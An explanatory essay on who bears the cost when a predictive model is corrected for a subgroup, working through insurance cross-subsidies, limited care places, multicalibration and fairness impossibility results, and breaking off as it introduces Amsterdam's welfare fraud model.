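# Who should bear the cost when a model is corrected for a subgroup

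## What a subgroup correction is and where its cost comes from

A subgroup correction is a change a developer makes to a predictive model because the model is wrong about one group of people. The model might set insurance prices, rank patients for a care programme, or select welfare applications for investigation. A subgroup is a set of people who share a trait, such as sex, race or nationality, and for whom the model's results are examined separately.

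The correction also affects people outside the subgroup. If prices have to cover costs, someone has to make up the difference when some customers are charged less. If a clinic has a hundred places, giving one to a patient means another patient doesn't get it. So whoever makes the correction also decides who bears its cost, and can easily do so without noticing.

### Scores, thresholds and calibration

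Models of this kind usually give each person a score that estimates the chance of some outcome or its likely cost. An organisation often turns the score into a decision by choosing a threshold and acting on everyone above it. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses diabetes screening in the United States as its example. Screening takes money and time, and by the paper's estimate a typical patient gains from it only above a 1.5% risk of having diabetes. A simple model estimates that risk from age and body mass index (weight relative to height), and the clinic offers screening to patients above 1.5%.

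Any threshold produces mistakes, even with a good model. Some people with diabetes score below it, and some people without diabetes score above it. The false positive rate is the share of people without diabetes who score above the threshold.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model is calibrated if the outcome occurs in about 20 of every 100 people to whom it gives a 20% risk, and likewise at other scores. Group calibration requires the same match within each subgroup. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) measures miscalibration in a subgroup as the average difference between observed outcomes and predicted risks. It also warns that a sound prediction can look wrong when doctors treat people because of their score, since the treatment changes the outcome.

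The diabetes model that ignores race is not calibrated by group. Among patients it scores at 1%, about 0.5% of White patients and about 1.6% of Asian patients have diabetes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a 30-year-old Asian patient who scores 1.15%, under the screening threshold, when the true rate for similar patients is close to 2%, and a 40-year-old White patient who scores 1.9% when the true rate is 1.3%. Across their survey data, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening likely to benefit them, and about 9% of White patients would have a screening whose burdens outweigh its benefits.

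A developer can fix this by giving the model group membership as an input or by fitting a separate model for each group, though US law makes the explicit use of race hard to defend. The developer can also recalibrate the model, adjusting its outputs after training until predicted and observed rates match. In the diabetes case, the correction helps patients in both groups. The tests cost money, but the country could afford to screen every adult if that made medical sense, so one patient's screening doesn't use up another's. When the total is fixed, a correction that gives more to one group leaves less for the other.

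### A price that is wrong for one group

Insurance is the clearest case of a total that has to add up. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) explains that the premium for a risk, in its simplest form, is the expected cost of accidents over the group that pays it. A price is actuarially fair when it equals the expected claims of the person or class that pays it.

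Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers. The 800 in group A pay 100 each and the 200 in group B pay 140 each. The firm's model is wrong about both groups, since the average customer actually costs 110 in group A and 100 in group B. Income is 80,000 from A plus 28,000 from B, or 108,000 in total. Costs are 88,000 for A plus 20,000 for B, which is also 108,000. The firm breaks even, so it has no financial reason to suspect a fault. Yet group B pays 8,000 more than it costs, which covers the 8,000 shortfall from group A. Economists call this transfer a cross-subsidy.

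The firm then finds the error and cuts B's price to 100. Its income drops to 100,000, while its costs stay at 108,000. There are three simple ways to cover the 8,000 shortfall.

| | A pays | B pays | Income | Who covers the 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 100 | 140 | 108,000 | B, through its high price |
| Each group pays its own cost | 110 | 100 | 108,000 | A |
| Everyone pays the same | 108 | 108 | 108,000 | A covers 6,400 and B 1,600 |
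| The firm absorbs the loss | 100 | 100 | 100,000 | The firm |

Prices of 110 for A and 100 for B are both actuarially fair. Members of A will see a 10% rise and may well regard it as a charge for B's benefit, although they are losing a discount that B was funding. Under a single price of 108, B still pays 8 per person above its cost, so a fifth of the old cross-subsidy remains even though the price looks neutral. If the firm charges everyone 100, A keeps its discount and the firm pays for it instead of B.

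Finding the error tells the firm what each group costs. It doesn't tell the firm which row of the table to pick.

### Correcting an error and refusing an accurate difference

Suppose the original prices stay the same, but members of A really cost 100 and members of B really cost 140. Income and cost are again 108,000, but each group now covers its own cost. If the firm or a legislature decides that B should still pay 100, income falls by the same 8,000 as in the earlier case, and the same three remedies are available at the same prices. But the single price of 108 now creates a transfer of 6,400 from A to B, whereas in the earlier case it shrank a transfer from B to A.

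So a price cut for B may replace a false prediction with a true one, or it may disregard a true prediction for some reason other than accuracy. People commonly describe both as correcting "bias", which is a large part of the confusion.

Barry and Charpentier sort a century of disputes over insurance pricing by how the price classes relate to real risk. Some classes fail to reflect the risk, through mistake or prejudice. Others reflect it correctly but are still unacceptable to many people, such as those based on genetic data in health insurance. A third kind correlates with claims without causing them. In US class actions of the 1980s, plaintiffs argued that women had cheaper motor claims because they drove fewer miles, so mileage was the legitimate basis for the price and sex only a proxy. A price based on sex could then be accurate for women on average but wrong for a woman who drives a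 lot. Whether a difference counts as accurate therefore depends partly on what else the insurer could have measured.

Pensions offer a clearer case of a correction being refused. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles employer that took larger pension contributions from women because women, as a class, live longer. The Court accepted this difference but held that it did not justify the practice. A later ruling, *Retired Public Employees' Association of California v. State of California*, quotes the Court's reasoning that even "a true generalization about the class" was not a sufficient reason.

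The remedies differ too. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2020) had participants act as employers and make wage offers to workers who had answered a set of questions. The employers saw details such as the workers' country, sex and age, but not their results. They offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men. In fact, Americans and Indians had done equally well, and women had done worse than men by more than the employers supposed. When the researchers showed employers the true group averages, the offers moved in the direction those averages implied.

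Information can therefore correct a false belief, but it has no such effect on a real difference. In the experiment, accurate beliefs would have meant higher offers to Americans and lower offers to women. Correcting an error about a group doesn't necessarily help it, so anyone who wants to help women in that market needs a reason beyond accuracy. Bohren and colleagues found that, of 105 economics papers testing for discrimination in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018, fewer than 7% examined whether the beliefs behind it were accurate.

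Refusing to act on an accurate difference between groups also does harm, sometimes to people nobody can identify. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city with 10,000 dollars to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss their hearing and end up in jail. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to keep as many people as possible out of jail spares 730, of whom 510 are White and 220 Black. An even split spares 710, with 355 in each group. No prediction is wrong in this example. There may be good reasons to prefer the even split, which keeps 135 more Black residents and 155 fewer White residents out of jail, but it leaves 20 more people in jail overall.

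Which of the two acts a developer is performing can also depend on what the score should predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems use to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. The score predicts medical spending, and its predictions were about right for both races. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But the score was far off as a guide to illness. At the score where the health system automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so a correct forecast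 of spending understated Black patients' needs.

The score has a serious error when judged by illness, but nothing to correct when judged by spending. Illness seems the better measure because the score's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, though the programme also aimed in part to save money. Either way, a developer has to name the outcome used to judge the score before calling a change a correction.

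### A hundred care places

Programmes like this one have limited places, so the cost of a correction falls on particular patients. Suppose a provider has 100 care places and gives them to the patients with the highest scores. After the developer corrects the score, 15 of those places go to members of group B instead of members of group A.

The provider can stop there, in which case 15 people in A lose a place. Or it can buy 15 more places at 4,000 each, for 60,000, so that nobody in A has to lose one. To guarantee that, it would also have to reserve places for those 15 people. If it filled the new places strictly by corrected score, they would go to whoever ranks 101st to 115th, who may be different people.

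The real numbers can be much larger than 15. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, one for one, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among those whom the system put forward automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase in the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help, but it also means that White patients lose about 29 of every 100 places. Those patients are healthier than the ones who replace them, which is the reason for the swap, but they still lose a service that their doctors may have thought worth having.

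### The possible payers

In both examples the bill can go to more people than the two groups in view.

- **The other group.** A's price rises from 100 to 110, or 15 people in A lose their places.
- **All users.** Everyone pays 108. In the care programme, the same nurses look after 115 patients and each patient gets less of their time.
- **The corrected group itself.** At a single price of 108, B still pays 1,600 more than it costs. B also pays if the better score needs extra tests or more personal data from its members, and it goes on paying the full 8,000 for as long as the firm delays.
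- **The developer or the deployer.** The firm loses 8,000, or the provider finds 60,000 in its own budget. The company that built the model and the organisation that uses it are often separate, and then the contract between them matters. The work of repair costs something as well: Obermeyer and colleagues helped the maker of the care score improve it without pay.
- **The taxpayer.** A public body funds the 15 places or makes up the firm's loss.
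- **People who come later.** If the provider takes the 60,000 out of next year's budget, next year's patients have 15 fewer places. If the firm covers its loss from reserves and then rebuilds them, 8,000 spread over 1,000 future customers is 8 each.

The cost can also be split among these payers, as it already is under the single price of 108. The arithmetic can't determine which of them has the strongest claim to be spared, because that is a question of fairness.

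### Why average accuracy hides them

Developers usually check calibration over everyone at once, or within a few groups fixed in advance. In the price example, the average predicted cost and the average true cost are both 108, before and after the firm corrects its prices to 110 for A and 100 for B. The average error is therefore zero both times, even though the correction shifts 8,000 in charges from B to A. An average that ignores the direction of errors does reflect the correction, falling from 16 to 0. But it would also have started at 16 if the firm had been *under*charging B by 40 and overcharging A by 10, so it doesn't show which group was subsidizing the other.

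The same thing happens with treatment decisions. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) uses an example of 50 men and 50 women, in which patients are treated if their predicted risk is above 50%. The model gives half the patients a score of 80% and the other half 20%, and both scores are exactly right over the whole population. But among the patients who score 80%, the 10 men have a true risk of 40% and the 40 women 90%. Among those who score 20%, the 40 men have a true risk of 10% and the 10 women 60%. The clinic therefore treats 10 men whose risk doesn't justify it and leaves untreated 10 women whose risk does. Correcting the scores takes those 10 men out of treatment and brings those 10 women in, so the clinic still treats 50 patients.

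Obermeyer and colleagues found something close to this with real patients. They trained models on the same data to predict different outcomes, including spending and illness, and compared the top 3% of scores from each. The patients ranked highest by the spending model accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, while those ranked highest by the illness model accounted for 12.1% and 14.8%. A buyer could reasonably call those differences modest, but the Black share of the top group was 14.1% under the spending model and 26.7% under the illness model.

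Requiring a correction to preserve accuracy does not help either. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) prove in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that for yes-or-no outcomes and models calibrated over the whole population, a change that preserves accuracy can only exchange one form of unfairness between groups for another.

Even separate averages for each group can leave it unclear who would lose from a correction. Modenesi and colleagues re-examined the care score in public synthetic data from the 2019 study, after converting it into a prediction of illness. They could detect no error overall. When they sorted the records into sets of similar patients, the score was too low for the sickest third and too high for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and within it a gap between Black and White patients remained. Simply comparing the two races mixes these two problems,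 and correcting each one takes places from different people. Raising the score for the sickest patients of both races takes places from healthier patients of both races, whereas raising it for Black patients relative to equally ill White patients takes places mainly from White patients.

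## Finding out whether the error can be removed at no one's expense

The best correction would fix the scores for one group without making anyone else worse off. Whether that is possible depends partly on why the model is wrong. A developer can remove some errors by spending money on data or a better model, but spending can't remove errors that reflect a real difference between groups.

### What caused the error

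The model may have seen too few members of the group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender whose applicants include a disadvantaged community with low average repayment. An algorithm built to maximise the lender's returns may concentrate on distinguishing between applicants outside that community and give everyone inside it the same low score. The lender then turns down members who would have repaid, and never collects the records that would expose the mistake. More data fixes this, but the lender can only get repayment records by making loans, and some of those loans will fail. The lender bears those losses unless it raises interest rates for its other borrowers.

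More records of the same kind won't help if the model is missing a variable it needs. In the extreme case that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention, the lender knows only whether an applicant belongs to the community. It has to measure something else, which costs money and takes away some of the applicants' privacy. The new variable also leaves some members of the group worse off. Suppose half the group is certain to default and half is certain to repay. A model that gives all of them a 50% risk is right about the group on average. Once the lender can tell the two halves apart, the estimated risk rises to 100% for those who will default and falls to zero for the rest.

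If the recorded outcome is wrong, extra data makes the model better at predicting the wrong thing. The care score had this problem because it predicted spending instead of illness. An ordinary calibration check misses the fault because it compares the predictions with the same records. Fixing it requires a better measure of the outcome, such as a medical examination or a review of case files, which can be expensive. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes a cheaper method that estimates and corrects group errors using imperfect labels. In a simulation where the researchers knew how the labels went wrong, the error of the estimate halved with every fourfold increase in data. A health system would rarely know this about its own labels, because it would need to know how much illness goes untreated in each group, which is usually the point in dispute.

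Sometimes the data is fine, but the developer has fitted one formula to groups that differ, as in the diabetes model that ignored race. Adding records only makes the formula a more precise compromise between the groups, weighted toward the largest. A more flexible model fixes this, often with little effort, unless the law forbids using the group trait. But because the old formula was a compromise, the new model changes scores for all the groups.

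Finally, the groups may have different base rates because the outcome really is more common in one of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs, a rare genetic disease that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A model that predicts a higher risk for them is correct, and lowering the prediction would make the model less accurate. People may still object that the model raises more false alarms in that group, and more data or a better model won't fully resolve that objection unless prediction becomes perfect.

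A developer can partly tell these causes apart. If the group's error shrinks as the training data grows from half the records to all of them, more data will probably help. If the error has levelled off, a more flexible model or a new variable is more likely to help. Neither result can show that the recorded outcome is wrong, because the error is measured against it.

### How multicalibration works

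Even with good records, a developer can't simply correct each group separately when the groups overlap. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, explains why, using the example of a hospital that scores patients to decide who gets a follow-up visit. The score can be too high for older patients and too low for patients of one clinic. Separate corrections would then give older patients of that clinic two different scores.

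Suppose the hospital estimates a 30% risk for each of 200 patients, and 30% of them do have the bad outcome. Half of the 200 are older and half attend the north clinic, with 50 patients in each combination of age and clinic. The rate is 40% among older patients and also 40% at the north clinic, so correcting for either age or clinic would give older patients at the north clinic a risk of 40%, although their true rate is 50%.

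Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires the scores to be calibrated in all the chosen groups at once, including overlapping ones.

1. The developer chooses the groups, the largest error to tolerate and the smallest group to cover, and divides the scores into bands.
2. For each group and each band, the developer looks at the people who are in both. Call this set a cell.
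3. If the cell is large enough, the developer compares its average prediction with its observed rate.
4. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the developer shifts every prediction in the cell by the size of the gap, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
5. People have now moved to new bands, which may upset other groups, so the developer goes through all the cells again. The procedure ends when no cell has too large a gap.

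For the 200 patients, it takes one round for age and one for clinic.

| 50 patients in each row | Original score | After the age round | After the clinic round | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, north clinic | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Older, south clinic | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Younger, north clinic | 30% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Younger, south clinic | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The second round works because the cells depend on the current score. By then the north clinic's patients are in two bands, 40% and 20%, and each band gets its own correction.

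Each correction makes the model more accurate in a way that is easy to calculate. Squared error is the average of (*y* − *v*)², where *v* is the prediction and *y* is 1 for people who have the outcome and 0 for everyone else. Within a cell whose observed rate is *m*, that average equals the average of (*y* − *m*)² plus (*m* − *v*)². Moving the prediction from *v* to *m* removes the last term. Over the whole population, then:

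fall in squared error = the cell's share of the population × gap²

If the cell holds 5% of people and the gap is 0.10, correcting it lowers squared error by 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The procedure must end because each correction lowers squared error, which can't go below zero. The hospital's original scores have a squared error of 0.21, so at most 420 corrections of 0.0005 are possible. In the table, each round takes off 0.01, which leaves 0.19.

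The developer doesn't have to give up overall accuracy to get calibration within groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) adds the condition that the developer must accept a more complex model, since every correction adds another rule to it.

The guarantee applies only to averages, though. The original 30% was exactly right for older patients of the south clinic, and the age round raised it to 40%. Squared error still fell overall because the gain for older patients of the north clinic was larger. The clinic round then corrected this, but if the developer had listed only age, the procedure would have left 100 patients with a new error in their predictions.

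### What small samples leave uncorrected

The observed rate in a small cell is partly due to chance. If the true rate is 30%, the observed rate typically differs from it by about 10 percentage points in a cell of 21 people, and by about 1 point in a cell of 2,100. If a group makes up 5% of the population and is spread evenly over ten score bands, a developer needs records on 420,000 people to have 2,100 members of the group in each band.

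The procedure checks the same records repeatedly, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also had to keep it from fitting the quirks of that data. In their version, the developer submits a guess about a cell and learns only that it is close enough or, if it isn't, receives a slightly noisy estimate of the true figure.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving the error takes roughly eight times as much data when the list of groups may grow as the developer asks for more precision. Ordinary calibration over the whole population needs only four times as much. The factor is also four when the list of groups is short and fixed, because the developer can then take the average in every combination of groups, though even ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

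The smallest groups fare worst, since the guarantee covers only groups above the minimum size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound for their method under which halving that minimum nearly triples the data required. A small minority is therefore likely to keep some of its error, and would then bear the harm itself.

Insurers normally give a group's own figures less weight when they have less data on the group. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026) do this in *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*. They give a group's own error a weight of *w*/(*w* + *c*), where *w* is the amount of data on the group and *c* is a number the insurer picks, and they give the remaining weight to the average error of everyone at that price. If *c* is 500, a group with 4,500 policy-years of data gets a weight of 0.9, and a group with 100 gets about 0.17.

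This protects small groups from large swings in price, but it can also leave them with the wrong price. In their tests, Denuit and colleagues applied a fifth of the correction in each round and stopped when no change exceeded 1% of the premium. Under that rule, if prices are right on average at each level, the remaining error can be at most about 6% of the premium for the group with a weight of 0.9, but as much as 30% for the group with a weight of one sixth. An insurer could tighten the rule, but it would then react more to chance.

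A regulator or customer who wants to check someone else's model faces a separate difficulty. Okoroafor proves that for some large families of groups, measuring a model's multicalibration error can take more computation than training a multicalibrated model from scratch. The number of searches needed by one of the paper's methods doubles with each additional score value, reaching about a million for a model with 20 possible scores. No fast method exists for the worst cases unless every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, has a fast randomised algorithm. A regulator that names a short list of groups largely avoids this difficulty, because it can calculate each group's error directly.

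### What happened when Meta used it

Until recently, almost all the evidence on multicalibration came from theory and public datasets. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at Meta, where a version of the method runs on hundreds of models and produces over a million predictions a second. The developer names traits such as age and country instead of listing groups. The software then fits small decision trees to the remaining errors and repeats this with the updated scores until results on held-out data stop improving.

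On one of Meta's platforms, 27 models already used a simpler recalibration, which adjusts all scores with a single curve. In live tests, the new method did significantly better on 24 of them. On another platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without the method. Log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, improved for 88.7% of the models, and calibration error improved for 86%. In a later comparison of 65 models, the figures were 80.3% and 86%.

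In the worst-affected tenth of models, calibration error rose by at least 7.6% in the first comparison and 26% in the later one. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the first comparison's failures and traced most of them to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data. They also warn that the safeguards may not hold if the population changes after training.

All these production figures are averages over everyone, so they don't show which users gained or lost. The public datasets are more informative. Across 11 of them, the new method reduced a measure of the worst group's miscalibration by 56% on average, with reductions ranging from 3% to 93%. The 2017 procedure reduced it by only 1.4% on average and increased it on four datasets. When the researchers looked only at a short list of groups named in advance, the reduction was 36% for the 2017 procedure and 54% for the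 new method.

Tax and colleagues acknowledge that their results conflict with a 2024 study by Hansen and colleagues, who found that ordinary recalibration often did about as well as multicalibration, and that practitioners might have to give up some accuracy to achieve multicalibration. Most of Tax's team worked at Meta and were testing their own tool, so I would not treat the question as settled. A developer should compare the methods on its own data.

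Meta's engineers also had trouble saying which groups deserved protection, and they refused to accept any loss of overall performance. A company with that attitude is unlikely to make a correction that lowers average accuracy even slightly.

### Why some differences remain

A model can be calibrated in two groups and still make very different mistakes in them. Suppose a screening test covers 1,000 people in each of two groups. In one group 200 people have the disease, and in the other 400 do. In both groups, the test catches 75% of the people with the disease, and 60% of the people it flags have it.

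In the group with 200 ill people, the test flags 250 people, 100 of whom are healthy. That is 12.5% of the 800 healthy people. In the group with 400 ill people, it flags 500, 200 of whom are healthy, which is 33% of the 600 healthy people. In both groups, 60% of the people flagged are ill, but a healthy person in the second group is far more likely to be flagged.

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this conflict is general for yes-or-no classifications. If base rates differ and a flag is equally reliable in both groups, an imperfect model can't also have equal false positive rates and equal rates of missed cases. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. They considered three conditions:

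- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Among people who have the outcome, both groups have the same average score.
- Among people who don't have the outcome, both groups have the same average score.

No model can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the point with weather forecasts for ten winter days in two cities. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in the other. It rains on eight days in the first and two in the second, so the forecasts are exactly right. The mayor of the rainy city complains that its two sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the sunny days in the other city. That is true, but nobody could have picked out those two days in advance.

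I think this defends the forecaster well, but it doesn't settle what to do with the forecasts. In the screening example, the clinic could raise the threshold for the group with more illness until that group's false positive rate fell to 12.5%, but it would then miss more people in the group who are ill. Someone has to decide which mistake matters more, as Amsterdam had to when it chose a fairness measure for its welfare fraud model.

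### How much a better model helps

The impossibility results say that some unfairness must remain, but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin, whose identity shows that changes preserving accuracy only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, put a figure on it. For a yes-or-no outcome:

imbalance + miscalibration = squared error × difference in group share

Imbalance is the difference in average score between the groups among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference in how often the outcome occurs between the groups among people with the same score. Both are weighted averages, with more weight where there are many people and the groups are well mixed. The difference in group share is the group's share of people with the outcome minus its share of people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

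The two sides agree in the weather example. The squared error of the forecasts is 0.16. The rainy city has 80% of all the rainy days and 20% of all the dry ones, a difference of 0.60, so the budget is 0.16 × 0.60 = 0.096. The forecasts are calibrated in each city, so the whole budget must be imbalance. The rainy city's forecast is 0.60 higher than the other city's on both rainy and dry days. Each of those two gaps has a weight of 0.08 and contributes 0.048, for a total of 0.096.

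The proof splits the covariance between the outcome and group membership, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, by score and then splits what is left by outcome. It relies on global calibration, meaning calibration over the whole population. An insurer whose customers pay 100 and cost 110 is not globally calibrated and has to fix its price levels before an identity of this kind applies.

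Suppose a model has a squared error of 0.20, and a group makes up 50% of the people with the outcome and 30% of the people without it. The budget is the squared error times the difference between those shares, 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.04. If the developer calibrates the scores within each group, the whole 0.04 is imbalance, and the burden falls on people whose scores are further from their actual outcome because of the group they belong to. If the developer removes the imbalance instead, the 0.04 becomes miscalibration, and two people with the same score have different risks. A better model with a squared error of 0.15 cuts the budget to 0.03.

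That is a reduction of a quarter, but it is hard to achieve. Correcting a cell with 5% of people and a gap of 0.10 lowers squared error from 0.20 to 0.1995, and the budget from 0.04 to 0.0399. Reaching 0.03 would take a hundred corrections of that size. A typical subgroup correction therefore changes the kind of unfairness much more than the amount. A large reduction usually needs new information about people, such as results from a better medical test.

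The budget has drawbacks as a guide to policy. It is a net figure, so it can be small even when a large imbalance hurts a group among people with the outcome, if a similar imbalance favours the group among people without it. The budget is also less closely tied to accuracy when the outcome is an amount, such as the cost of a claim, instead of a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example with a continuous outcome in which an imperfect model is both calibrated and balanced although the groups differ. For such outcomes, a more accurate model can have a larger budget.

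Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four public datasets about reoffending, income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model on a growing number of variables and recalibrated each one over the whole population. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness fell almost exactly as the identity predicts. This mainly confirms that the estimates work on samples of ordinary size, since the identity is proven algebraically.

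Their other experiment is more relevant to current practice. They applied fairness methods from two widely used software libraries, along with a model they trained with a penalty for imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. They also tended to make the model less accurate, which increased total unfairness. On the reoffending data, narrowing the gap in scores among people who did reoffend reversed the gap among people who didn't. A developer who reports only the measure that improved will miss these effects.

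### Prices that pay for themselves

A price that covers total claims can still include a cross-subsidy. Suppose 100 drivers pay 300 each. The 50 with newer cars claim 330 on average, and the 50 with older cars claim 270. Premiums and claims both total 30,000, but the owners of older cars pay 1,500 towards the claims of the others.

Denuit and colleagues show that a multicalibrated premium removes the cross-subsidy between groups. Within each group, the people who pay a given price have average costs equal to that price, so each group's premiums cover its own costs at every price. In the example, owners of newer cars, who are half the customers, would pay 330, a 10% increase, and owners of older cars would pay 270. Cross-subsidies can remain within a group, for instance between people who drive a lot and people who drive little.

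They tried the method on 677,991 French motor policies, with vehicles in three age groups. The original model's prices were too low at the top of the range. On policies held back for testing, a standard measure of prediction error fell from 36,311 for the original prices to 33,883 after price levels were corrected for everyone, and to 33,780 after a further correction by vehicle age. The general correction therefore produced about 96% of the improvement. The correction by age removed the remaining differences between the groups, but it made the prices somewhat worse at ranking risky drivers above safe ones. The Gini coefficient, which measures that ranking, fell from 0.724 after the general correction to 0.688 after the one by age.

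Vehicle age is an easy case because insurers may price on it. Suppose instead that 330 and 270 were the average costs of men and women who all pay 300. Both groups would be self-financing only if the insurer charged them different prices, which European Union law has forbidden on grounds of sex since December 2012. Denuit and colleagues prove that banning a trait from pricing requires some cross-subsidy unless the price already reflects everything the insurer could learn about expected claims from that trait.

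The insurer can still measure that cross-subsidy. Denuit and colleagues distinguish the price a customer pays from the insurer's internal estimate of what the customer will cost, which may take the customer's sex into account. The difference is the transfer to or from that customer. A regulator can therefore ask how much money moves between men and women even when pricing by sex is banned, provided the insurer may hold data on customers' sex.

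### Better scores and fewer places

A correction can improve every wrong score and still leave people worse off. Suppose the hospital has 50 follow-up visits to give to its 200 patients. When all the patients had a score of 30%, a lottery was the fair way to choose, and each had a one in four chance. After the correction, all 50 visits go to the older patients of the north clinic, whose risk is 50%. The other 150 patients lose their chance of a visit, even though their scores are now exactly right.

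The hospital's visits now reach about 25 of the patients who were heading for a bad outcome, up from about 15. If a visit costs 100 and each of the ten extra cases saves the hospital 400 in later treatment, it gains 4,000, enough to pay for 40 more visits. The other 150 patients used to get 37 or 38 visits between them, so the hospital could make the correction without reducing their visits as a group if it spent the savings on them. If the savings are too small to cover those visits, or the hospital spends them on something else, those patients will get fewer visits than before.

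## Choosing a method of correction: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

After the hospital's correction, 150 patients lost their chance of a visit because there were only 50 visits to give. An agency that uses scores to decide whom to investigate has a similar problem, except that being selected is what harms people. Suppose it investigates 100 people a month, 60 from group B and 40 from group A, and discovers that its model overstates the risk in group B. With accurate scores, 15 of the 60 would fall below the threshold. The developer can correct the model in several ways, and the method affects who is harmed.

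### Who pays under each method

The developer could recalibrate group B separately, which lowers its scores. Fifteen people in B then avoid an investigation, and nobody in A faces a new one. But a single curve for the whole group keeps its members in the same order, so anyone the model wrongly ranks above others in B stays above them. The agency also has to know each person's group when it scores them, which may be illegal if the group is a race or nationality.

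Dropping a variable often fails to avoid this, as *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for the city's own developers, explains. In its example, a school removes nationality from its admissions model, but the model still admits hardly any foreign applicants because postcode is closely related to nationality. If the dropped variable did carry useful information, predictions become less accurate for people in both groups, as they did for patients when the diabetes model ignored race.

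With separate thresholds, the agency leaves the scores unchanged and raises the threshold for B until it selects 45 people instead of 60. If B's scores were too high, the result is much the same as recalibration. If they were accurate, the agency no longer investigates some people in B whom it would have investigated in A, and the taxpayer covers the overpayments it misses.

Reweighting changes the model itself by making some past cases count more in training and others less, so that the model learns a weaker link between the group and the outcome. The developer needs to know the group membership of people in the training data, but not of the people the agency scores later. However, anyone's score may change, and the developer can't easily tell in advance whose will rise.

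Collecting more data costs the agency money and burdens the people who supply it. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an advice on welfare checks for the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, recommends adding random samples. An agency that investigates only the people its model suspects learns little about its mistakes with everyone else. But if 7% of applications deserve an investigation, a random sample of 1,000 would put about 930 people through an unnecessary one.

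| Method | Who pays if the total can change | What happens if the total must stay at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate recalibration | Almost nobody, if B's scores were too high | The next people in the ranking, mostly from A, fill the 15 slots |
| Dropping a variable | Low-risk people who can no longer be told apart from others | More investigations go to these people, and fewer to real cases |
| Reweighting | People in any group whose traits now raise their score | Each person in B who drops out makes room for someone else |
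| Separate thresholds | The taxpayer, if B's scores were right | A's threshold has to fall, so people in A pay |
| More data | The agency and the people it studies | Random checks use up slots meant for suspected cases |

### When the number of investigations is fixed

The last column matters because many agencies plan their work around a fixed number of staff. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resource-Constrained Fairness* that most fairness software ignores such limits.

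When the number of investigations is fixed, the harm from a correction can be measured in swaps, in which one person leaves the list selected for investigation and another joins it. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit, 700 of the applications contain serious errors, and a correction swaps 50 investigations. At worst, every swap replaces an application that has serious errors with one that doesn't, and the agency finds 50 fewer of the 700, or about 7%. A correction that removes a real mistake should do better than that, and may even help the agency find more cases.

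The cost also depends on capacity. An agency that investigates only 20 people can't make more than 20 swaps, and one that investigates nearly everyone has few people left to swap in. In the experiments by Goethals and colleagues, the cost of fairness was usually highest between these extremes, near the number of people the model would select without a capacity limit.

They also prove that, when the total number of investigations is fixed, minimizing harm to the worst-off group leads to equal harm across groups. As long as one group suffers less than the worst-off group, the agency can reduce the greatest harm by shifting an investigation from the worst-off group to the other. It can repeat this until harm is equal. The proof assumes that a group's harm always rises with the number of its members under investigation.

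That is a fairly strong argument for spreading the burden evenly, but only if the total is fixed. A clinic short of places needs money to add more, whereas an agency that investigates too many people can investigate fewer. It will miss some overpayments as a result, which recipients may have to repay later.

### How Smart Check worked

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that there are few independent evaluations of the systems public agencies use. Amsterdam is an exception because it gave journalists the code of its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, and ran their tests on personal data it couldn't legally hand over. The resulting analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, covers the model from its training to its failure.

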